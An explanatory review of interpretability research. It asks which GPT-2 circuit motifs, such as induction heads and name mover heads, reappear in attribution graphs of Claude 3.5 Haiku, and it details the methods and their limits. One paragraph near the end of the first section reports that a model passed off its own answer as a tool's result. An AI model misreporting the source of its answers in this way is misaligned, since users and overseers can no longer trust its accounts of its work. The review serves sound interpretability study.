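# Which circuit motifs from GPT-2 reappear in attribution graphs of production language models

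## Circuits, motifs and the two methods used to find them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs in enough detail that a person can follow the steps. They now mainly study language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its predictions are good. Nobody writes down the procedure the model follows, so researchers have to recover it from the finished weights, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

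From 2021 to 2024, many of the most detailed results came from small models, especially GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers named the mechanisms they found, such as induction heads, name movers and backup heads, and hoped they weren't peculiar to small models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) analyzed models of at most two layers to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger ones.

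In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published mechanisms it had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time. This made it possible to check which of the GPT-2 patterns reappear in a production model. The check is somewhat indirect because the team used a new method, the attribution graph, which divides a model into different parts from the ones the GPT-2 researchers had named.

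### The parts of a transformer

Both GPT-2 and Claude are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. It does no processing itself, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers. Because reading and adding are linear, a researcher can multiply out the weights between an early component and a much later one to find the strength of their direct connection.

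A typical layer has two parts. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes information within a single token position. The attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the stream.

A head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit (query and key) decides which earlier positions the head attends to. If x_i is the residual stream at the current position and x_j the stream at some earlier one, the head computes a score

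x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

for each j, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into attention weights A_ij that add up to one. Its OV circuit (output and value) decides what the head copies from the attended positions and how it changes that information on the way. The head adds

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

to the stream at position i.

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the final word might place 0.6 of its attention on "Mary". The QK circuit determines that weight, and the OV circuit determines the effect of attending there, such as making "Mary" a more likely next word. Someone who knows only the OV circuit can tell what the head would copy from any position, but not why it copied from this one.

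After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If two logits differ by d, the token with the higher logit is e^d times as probable as the other.

### Circuits, motifs and features

A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. A motif is a pattern of components and connections that recurs across circuits for different tasks. The GPT-2 studies and the Claude studies differ in what they count as a component.

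The GPT-2 studies mostly used whole attention heads as their units of analysis, while the Claude studies use features. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that often stands for a recognisable concept, such as Texas, or words that rhyme with "grab it". Features are learned by a sparse dictionary, a separately trained network that describes the model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers use features because the model's neurons are hard to interpret, since a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

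It is still unclear how necessary it is to use learned features instead of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common type of dictionary, and they traced circuits directly on neurons. A year earlier, the Anthropic team had compared its own features with neurons and found the features better on every measure it used, though it counted only neurons above an activation threshold. A circuit diagram made of features is therefore one of several possible descriptions of the model, and a diagram of the same computation could look different if it used other units.

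### How the GPT-2 studies worked

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, few enough for a researcher to test all 144. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind. It examines indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should end the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The researchers chose this task because a simple rule solves it (of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause), which gave them some idea what to look for. They generated examples from 15 sentence templates and random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

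For every IOI sentence, Wang and colleagues made a partner with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats in the partner sentence, so it has no single right answer. To patch a head, they ran the model on the original sentence, replaced the head's activity with its activity on the partner sentence, and measured how far the score fell. A large fall meant that the head carried information the task needs. They also devised a narrower version, path patching, which replaces the activity only along the direct route from one head to a chosen destination. This let them distinguish heads that act on the output directly from heads that act through other heads. They used it to work backwards from the logits, one group of heads at a time.

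Ablation tests how a model behaves without a component. Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its mean over the partner sentences. They found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output. Mean ablation removes information that varies across the partner sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. The choice of partner sentences therefore determines what an experiment can detect. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over the IOI sentences themselves, the ablation would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them.

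They assigned each head a role based on these measurements, where the head attends, and what its OV circuit writes when it attends there. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven named groups. When they ablated everything outside it, the circuit kept 87% of the original score.

A role found in this way describes what a head does on one task, and the same head may do unrelated things in other text. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers out of their circuit of 26 heads. They found that the model still did the IOI task well when they ablated any single MLP layer after the first, but failed when they ablated all of the later ones together. The MLP layers evidently contribute something to IOI that the circuit does not explain.

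### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph instead covers a single prompt, without a contrasting one, and its nodes are features that stand in for the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method and tried it mainly on 18L, an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its simplest cases is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

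The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which uses sparsely active features to stand in for the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. Its activation equals its input if that input exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because an active feature contributes to the reconstructed MLP output of its own layer and every later layer. Training penalises both the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real MLP outputs and the amount of feature activity. The second penalty keeps the number of active features small enough for people to read.

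Because CLT features reach across layers, the graphs are much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that pass along the same signal. The CLT collapsed this chain into first-layer features. The result is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that its causal structure no longer matches that of the model, which may carry out the repeated steps.

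For the prompt under study, the researchers next build a local replacement model. They replace the MLP layers with the CLT's features and add a correction at each point for whatever the CLT failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. These adjustments guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two compute in the same way.

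Fixing these quantities has a mathematical purpose. Once they are constants, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the researchers can write it as the product of the source feature's activation and a weight:

A = a_s · w

Here w adds up every direct route from source to target, whether it stays at one position or passes through the OV circuits of attention heads. As an invented example, suppose the target is a feature that promotes the word "Austin", with a threshold of 1.5. A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0. A feature for naming a capital, with activation 3 and weight 0.4, contributes 1.2. A third feature, with activation 2 and weight −0.35, contributes −0.7. The correction for the CLT's errors adds 0.3. The sum is 2.8, above the threshold, so the "Austin" feature activates at 2.8. Without the "Texas" feature, the sum would be 0.8 and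 the "Austin" feature would be inactive. The attribution graph for a prompt has the active features, input tokens, error corrections and candidate outputs as its nodes, and all such contributions as its edges.

Even a short prompt can produce a raw graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output, directly and indirectly, and dropping the weakest nodes. At the usual setting, this removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people then group by hand those that play the same part on the prompt. For example, on an acronym prompt containing the word "Digital", three features responded to that word in different spellings and contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

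At this point the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by steering, which means raising or lowering the activity of a group of features and observing the effect. When Lindsey and colleagues pushed the "Dallas" features below zero in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

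Steering holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, they found that one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over the following layers, so short steps in a graph deserve more trust than long chains.

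### How much of Claude 3.5 Haiku the graphs capture

The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The best CLT for 18L has 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%, so the production model's graphs are based on a CLT with nearly twice the error of the research model's. When Ameisen and colleagues ran 18L with its CLT in place and no error corrections, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of a set of test prompts, from which they had excluded the easiest.

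Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and they write that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their selection a "biased sample" and offer the cases as existence proofs. The cases can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but they are very weak evidence that one is missing, since a GPT-2 motif absent from them may be at work in the other three quarters of the prompts.

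### Three blind spots

Attention is the most serious gap for a comparison with GPT-2, where most of the named mechanisms are attention heads. The method freezes attention weights, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. In the invented example above, the weight of 0.5 between "Texas" and "Austin" might be an attention weight of 0.8 multiplied by 0.625 for the rest of the route. The method takes the 0.8 as given, so the graph has no edges leading to it.

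Ameisen and colleagues show the consequence of holding attention fixed with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the right option, 1945, is labelled B. In the graph, a feature for text that follows "(B)" promotes the answer "B", but nothing shows how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They separately found three features that respond to correct options and strongly affect the answer, presumably by directing attention. Their steering experiments cannot supply the missing explanation, because they also hold attention fixed. To address this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added QK attributions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. These break an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. But in February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions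 Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

A graph also omits features that are inactive on its prompt, even though their inactivity can be what matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the standard graph has no node for them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features active on either. This was, in effect, a return to the contrasting prompts of the GPT-2 studies. Without a suitable second prompt or a good guess, nobody would know which of the millions of inactive features to add.

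Error nodes hold the activity that the CLT failed to reproduce. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a path backward stops at an error node, and nobody can interpret the node. How much of the computation error nodes hide depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitals and misspellings, which it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace the refusal back to its source.

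### Three questions for each motif

A comparison between the two bodies of work has to separate three questions: whether the same function recurs, whether it is implemented in the same way, and whether the method could have detected it.

Function is the easiest to compare, because one can describe it without naming any components. Researchers can test the claim "something carries the right name to the final position" in any model, whatever units they use. A positive result is useful but not very informative, because any model that correctly completes the sentence about Mary and John must somehow get the name to the end.

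Implementation concerns which components perform a computation and in what order. It is hard to compare because GPT-2 circuits are described in terms of attention heads, which are never nodes in an attribution graph. The copying that heads do is included in the edges, and a single edge can combine the work of many heads. A graph may therefore show that copying took place but not whether one specialised head did it or twenty heads shared it. Features are also hard to match between graphs because they tend to be narrower than the concepts people name. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew larger. Two graphs may therefore reflect the same mechanism even if they share no features.

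A motif's absence from an attribution graph is informative only if the method would have shown the motif had it been there. In GPT-2 small, some heads take over a job only after a researcher ablates the heads that normally do it. A graph of an undisturbed prompt could hardly show these backup heads, so not finding them in Haiku's graphs is no evidence that Haiku lacks them. The early GPT-2 studies have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues never intervened on individual features inside the MLP layers, so a mechanism that appears in Haiku's features but not in the GPT-2 circuit may also exist in GPT-2. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* narrows that gap a little by training CLTs on GPT-2 small itself.

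Most of the published evidence on production models comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Little has been published on newer models. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), Anthropic computed attribution graphs for some transcripts, using a crosscoder, another type of dictionary, instead of the CLT. The card includes a simplified diagram of one graph. In that transcript, a software tool had returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, as if the tool had produced it. The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's result, and the other, which determined the model's answer, attended to an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question. A single diagram cannot establish whether the motifs found in Haiku also occur in later models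 in general.

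## Induction: repeating what followed an earlier match

The best-known mechanism from the early work is induction. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the model makes B a more likely next token. Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice. Once a model has learned induction, it gives "Dursley" a high probability after the next "Mrs", and if the next word is "Potter", it predicts that word less well than it did before learning induction. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the model cannot be relying on memorised word pairs.

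### The two-head circuit

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit from the weights of a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so in the sequence A B, the residual stream at B also contains the information that A came before. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with this information at every earlier position and attends to B, where it matches. The head's OV circuit then copies B to the current position and raises B's logit.

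The part of the induction head's attention score that does the matching is

x_iᵀ W_QK W_prev x_{j−1}

where x_i is the vector of the current token, x_{j−1} is the vector of the token just before a candidate position j, W_prev is the OV circuit of the previous-token head, and W_QK is short for W_Qᵀ W_K. The trained weights make this term large when the two tokens are the same. The token at j itself, which the head will copy, has almost no influence on whether the head attends to it.

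One head could not do this alone, because its score for a position depends only on the residual streams at that position and the current one. The stream at B contains nothing about A until another head writes it there. Models with a single attention layer therefore never develop induction heads.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing induction. It adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some of its heads use these vectors for a kind of pointer arithmetic. A head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position to the second. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, which is B. This method requires positional information in the residual stream. Models with rotary embeddings, a common alternative that brings position in when a head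 computes its attention scores, cannot use it in this form. A newer model could therefore show the same induction behaviour as GPT-2 but have only one of its two mechanisms.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Weights are much harder to read in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. They showed a model a sequence of random tokens twice. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy, and raise the logit of the token it attended to. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to plausible next words in ordinary English.

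The team wanted to know whether these heads explain in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They followed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training. In-context learning rose abruptly early on, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.) Induction heads formed in the same short window in every model with more than one layer. The timing suggests that induction heads contribute to the improvement, but anything else that formed in that window could also explain it.

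Two interventions gave stronger evidence. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token on its own. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise barely have any, and appeared earlier in two-layer models. In the second, they ablated heads one at a time in small models. Nearly all in-context learning in models without MLP layers came from induction heads. Ablating these heads also clearly reduced in-context learning in models with MLP layers, but the team considered this only suggestive evidence that they were its main source. They had no ablations for their large models, because the compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than model size. For those models, they described the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as "medium, correlational".

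They also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test but did something more abstract too. One attended to the corresponding word in another language. Another helped to label lines of text by their pattern of words, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. The team conjectured that large models generalise the rule to [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* need only be similar to A and B. They could not work out these heads' mechanisms to check this.

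### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic tests induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the original circuit, an earlier head would record at "Sally" that "Aunt" came just before it, and the second "Aunt" would match that record.

The attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 contains neither step. It has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to features for saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model predicted "Sally" because the name had occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to that mention, because attention was frozen. Older methods had explained this in tiny models, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that the case might be "a kind of regression".

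### Explaining an attention score

Four months later, Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to recover the missing part. Since an attention score is a product of two residual streams, writing each stream as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (u_mᵀ W_QK v_n) + bias and error terms

Here a_m and u_m are the activation and direction of feature m at the query position, where the head writes. Similarly, b_n and v_n are the activation and direction of feature n at the key position, which the head may attend to. Researchers sort the terms by size to see which pairs of features raised or lowered the score.

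As an invented example, suppose an "Aunt" feature is active at 3 on the second "Aunt". At "Sally", a feature for names of aunts and uncles is active at 2 and a general first-name feature at 4. If the weights pairing the "Aunt" feature with these two features are 0.5 and 0.1, the pairs contribute 3.0 and 1.2 to the attention score. Bias and error contribute −0.2, bringing the total to 4.0. If the score at "visiting" is 1.0, the head attends to "Sally" about 20 times as strongly, because the softmax turns a difference of 3 into a ratio of e³. Removing the feature for names of aunts and uncles would lower the score at "Sally" to 1.0, so the head would attend equally to both words.

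The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention itself, which also depends on the scores at other positions. If the text also mentioned an Aunt Rose, with a score of 6.0, "Sally" would get only about a seventh as much attention as "Rose", even though the score for "Sally" was unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions matter.

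They also needed to know which heads to examine. Their answer was head loadings, which divide an edge of the graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where a and v are the activation and direction of each feature and O_h V_h is the head's OV circuit. A head has a large loading if it attends strongly from p_t to p_s and if what it copies from there points in the direction of the target feature.

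This calculation is impractical on the earlier graphs because an edge between features many layers apart can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the CLT with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head. But effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, which makes that part of the graph harder to interpret and more specific to the prompt.

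### What the heads in Haiku match on

With these tools, Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the circuit. On the first "Sally", features meaning "the previous token was Aunt" get their input from "Aunt" features one position earlier, and nearly all the strong edges pass through the same group of heads. On the second "Aunt", another small set of heads attends back to "Sally" and carries its features forward, raising the logit of "Sally".

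Unlike in the original, however, the matching depends on what the words mean. The heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" combine two heuristics. One raises the score of any name, and the other raises the score of names of aunts and uncles. For the heads that attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", the scores come mainly from first-name features on "Sally" interacting with features for titles that precede a name, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". A pure previous-token head would attend one position back whatever the words were.

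To test the match on names of aunts and uncles, the researchers turned down the features for such names at "Sally", but only in the input to the relevant heads' QK circuits. The heads' OV circuits could still copy "Sally" if the heads attended to it. The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of all heads in the model. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. It evidently still represented that an aunt's name should come next but no longer retrieved the one in the text.

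The prompt is a weak test of strict induction because "Sally" is the only name in it. A head that attended to any name would produce the right answer without matching anything to "Aunt". The steering result is evidence against this rule, because the features involved are specific to aunts and uncles, but a match on that category is still less specific than a match on the token "Aunt".

A variant of the prompt gives better evidence of literal matching. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features on the second "Mary" interact with features on "Sue" that represent "token after 'Mary'". This is the match from the 2021 circuit, seen as a pair of features in a production model. Features for names of aunts and uncles are also active at both positions and interact with each other.

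Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms, such as "Mary" interacting with the feature for names of aunts and uncles. Comparing a single combined property would produce these terms, because it multiplies everything on the query side by everything on the key side. The table of interactions therefore has a rank of at least two, so at least two separate comparisons add up to the score. Others also contribute, including a general bias toward attending to names. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification".

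### What the Aunt prompts leave untested

The largest gap in this explanation is how position affects attention. If a text mentions several people with titles, the head on "Sally" should attend to the title right next to it, but the feature pairs that Kamath and colleagues found do not explain why it would attend to that title rather than another. The researchers expect position to matter here and leave the question for later work. In models with rotary embeddings, position also affects the attention score without being in the residual stream, so a list of feature pairs would miss part of the explanation. It is therefore unclear whether the heads that write "the last token was Aunt" would count as previous-token heads on other text or mainly link names to titles.

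The steering test also covered only the match at the second "Aunt", so the attributions are the only evidence for the link from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". A further experiment could use two aunts with different names and vary their order and distance to distinguish matching by meaning from matching by position.

Outside researchers can now try this on an open model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has added attention nodes to the graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, along with the feature pairs that explain where each node attends. These nodes come from a learned dictionary of attention components, not from the model's own heads. Each component can write in only one direction, but a rule that copies any token needs many directions, so one induction head may appear as many separate nodes.

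### Literal and fuzzy induction on ordinary text

Two prompts are too few to show what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic scored each of Haiku's heads on a broad range of ordinary documents, measuring how strongly it attends from a repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, antonyms, corresponding items in two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

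One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attends from the later word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair of features in the attention score combines a vowel sound at the end of the current line with a line break that follows the same sound. The head's matching, done by the QK circuit, is fuzzy, but its copying is literal, since a line-break feature at the attended position becomes a feature for producing a line break. Olsson and colleagues had guessed in 2022 that abstract induction heads would use richer matching and also copy more abstract content, but the rhyme head confirms only the guess about matching.

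Open models contain heads that copy something more abstract than a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found heads that copy whole words. When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", which is split into several tokens, a token-level induction head attends to the first token. A concept-level head attends to the last, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word. Ablating the concept-level heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token-level heads were ablated instead, the model could still translate but failed to copy nonsense, and it paraphrased a sentence about rereading "not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" when asked to repeat it. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, and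 the results for token-level heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

Literal and meaning-based copying can therefore coexist in one model, and each can partly substitute for the other. Llama-2-7b still repeated ordinary English words well with either group ablated. The same may be true of Haiku, where "Mary" matched literally and "name of an aunt or uncle" matched by category, but nobody has published the corresponding ablations.

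### Do induction heads drive learning from examples?

Induction heads became famous mainly for the suggestion that they explain in-context learning. Today, "in-context learning" usually refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Literal induction cannot produce this answer because "Cairo" does not occur in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose to measure how much a model's predictions improve from the 50th to the 500th token, which is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks.

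The main rival explanation is the function-vector head, which writes a compact vector representing the task, such as "give the capital". Adding that vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

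The heads that scored highest on the two measures were mostly different, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. This overlap may have misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated all the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than it did with random heads. When they spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, the effect in models above a billion parameters was about the same as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. The gap between the effects of the two kinds of head grew with model size, from about zero in the 70-million-parameter model.

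On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads instead had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although their lead shrank with scale. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one name for two abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, but never the reverse. They conjectured that induction is a stepping stone, so it would still help few-shot learning develop even if the finished model hardly needs it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, excluding from the loss the 31.7% of positions where copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of tokens would give the right answer.

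After 5,000 steps, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions scored 93.5%, so copying got worse because of which positions were ignored. The altered model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer instead of a copied one, it averaged 19.5% at the end of training, against 20.6% for the normal model. The right answer sometimes appears in the examples for these tasks. When the team prevented this, the altered model did better than the normal one, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

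A model therefore does not need the abrupt arrival of strong induction heads to learn from examples, at least at this scale. Induction could still play a weaker role. The altered model still had some heads with an induction-like attention pattern, both models did poorly on many of the tasks, and the main comparison used only one training run per model, though two additional runs showed similar trends.

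Later results suggest that induction heads and function-vector heads do different jobs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. However, this task depends on recurring sequences, and the control ablated random heads, so the experiment does not separate the effect of pure induction heads from that of induction heads that are also function-vector heads.

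*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does make that separation, in three models with 3 billion parameters. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did. Ablating induction heads hurt next-token prediction more at later positions in the text, and in two of the models it eventually hurt more than ablating function-vector heads. One of those two models grew deeper during training, and the other runs some of its layers twice. Their few-shot learning also relied more on induction heads than the standard model's did, so the importance of induction depends on architecture and not only on size. None of these experiments included a Claude model, so the role of induction in Haiku's few-shot learning is unknown.

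### How much of the GPT-2 mechanism recurs

Induction recurs in Haiku as a function. The model retrieves what followed an earlier match, stops doing so when researchers disrupt the match, and has heads that copy literally on ordinary text. This conclusion covers only copying. Even in the open models where researchers could test the stronger idea that induction accounts for most learning from examples, the results weigh against it.

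Haiku implements induction in broadly the same way as the original circuit. In both, one set of heads writes information about a token onto the next position, and another set attends based on that information and copies from the position it attends to. This corresponds to GPT-2's previous-token route. Nobody has traced the role of position in Haiku, so it is unknown whether Haiku also has anything like the pointer arithmetic.

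Induction in GPT-2 was also more spread out than a diagram with two heads suggests, so the use of many heads distinguishes production models from it less clearly than it seems to. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that ablating the single strongest induction head had a weak or statistically insignificant effect on copying in the GPT-2 family. A likely reason is that other heads also contribute. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that the five heads that stood out in the standard behavioural test accounted for only 60.8% of a model's ability to copy from context, while a larger group that included them accounted for virtually all of it. The result held in six models, including GPT-2 small.

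GPT-2 may also do some matching by meaning, the part of Haiku's induction that looks most new. Researchers identified GPT-2's induction heads mainly with repeated random tokens. These have no shared meaning to match, so the test could confirm literal induction but could not reveal whether a head also matches "aunt" with "uncle".

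## Mover heads: carrying the answer to the final position

A language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the final position, so any information it needs from earlier in the text has to reach that position. Induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they would copy "the", because "the" followed the earlier "to". GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" using heads that attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues called these name mover heads.

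Any head that attends from the final position to the answer and copies it can be called a mover head. The copying is easier to explain than how the head comes to attend to the right place, and work on the IOI circuit gives the most detailed early account of the latter.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit follows a simple rule: find the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

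Two groups of heads first detect the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". In other text, this would make "went" a more likely next word. Here, later heads use the induction heads' output to recognize that "John" is a repeat and to locate where the name first occurred.

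Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move this signal to the final position, "to", where they place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". The signal then enters the queries of the three name movers, which are in later layers, and reduces their attention to "John". The name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

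Suppose a name mover would give "Mary" and the first "John" the same attention score without the S-inhibition signal. If the signal lowers the score for "John" by 2, the head attends to "Mary" e² (about 7.4) times as strongly as to that "John". The head copies any name it attends to, so this shift in attention is enough to favour "Mary". The circuit also contains heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the name movers.

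Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately from the attention. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, applied a head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits, as if the head had put all its attention on that name. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On real IOI sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

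"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the S-inhibition heads by patching only the route from these heads to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Further experiments separated the signal for which name to avoid from the signal for which position to avoid. Both had an effect, but the position signal had a larger one.

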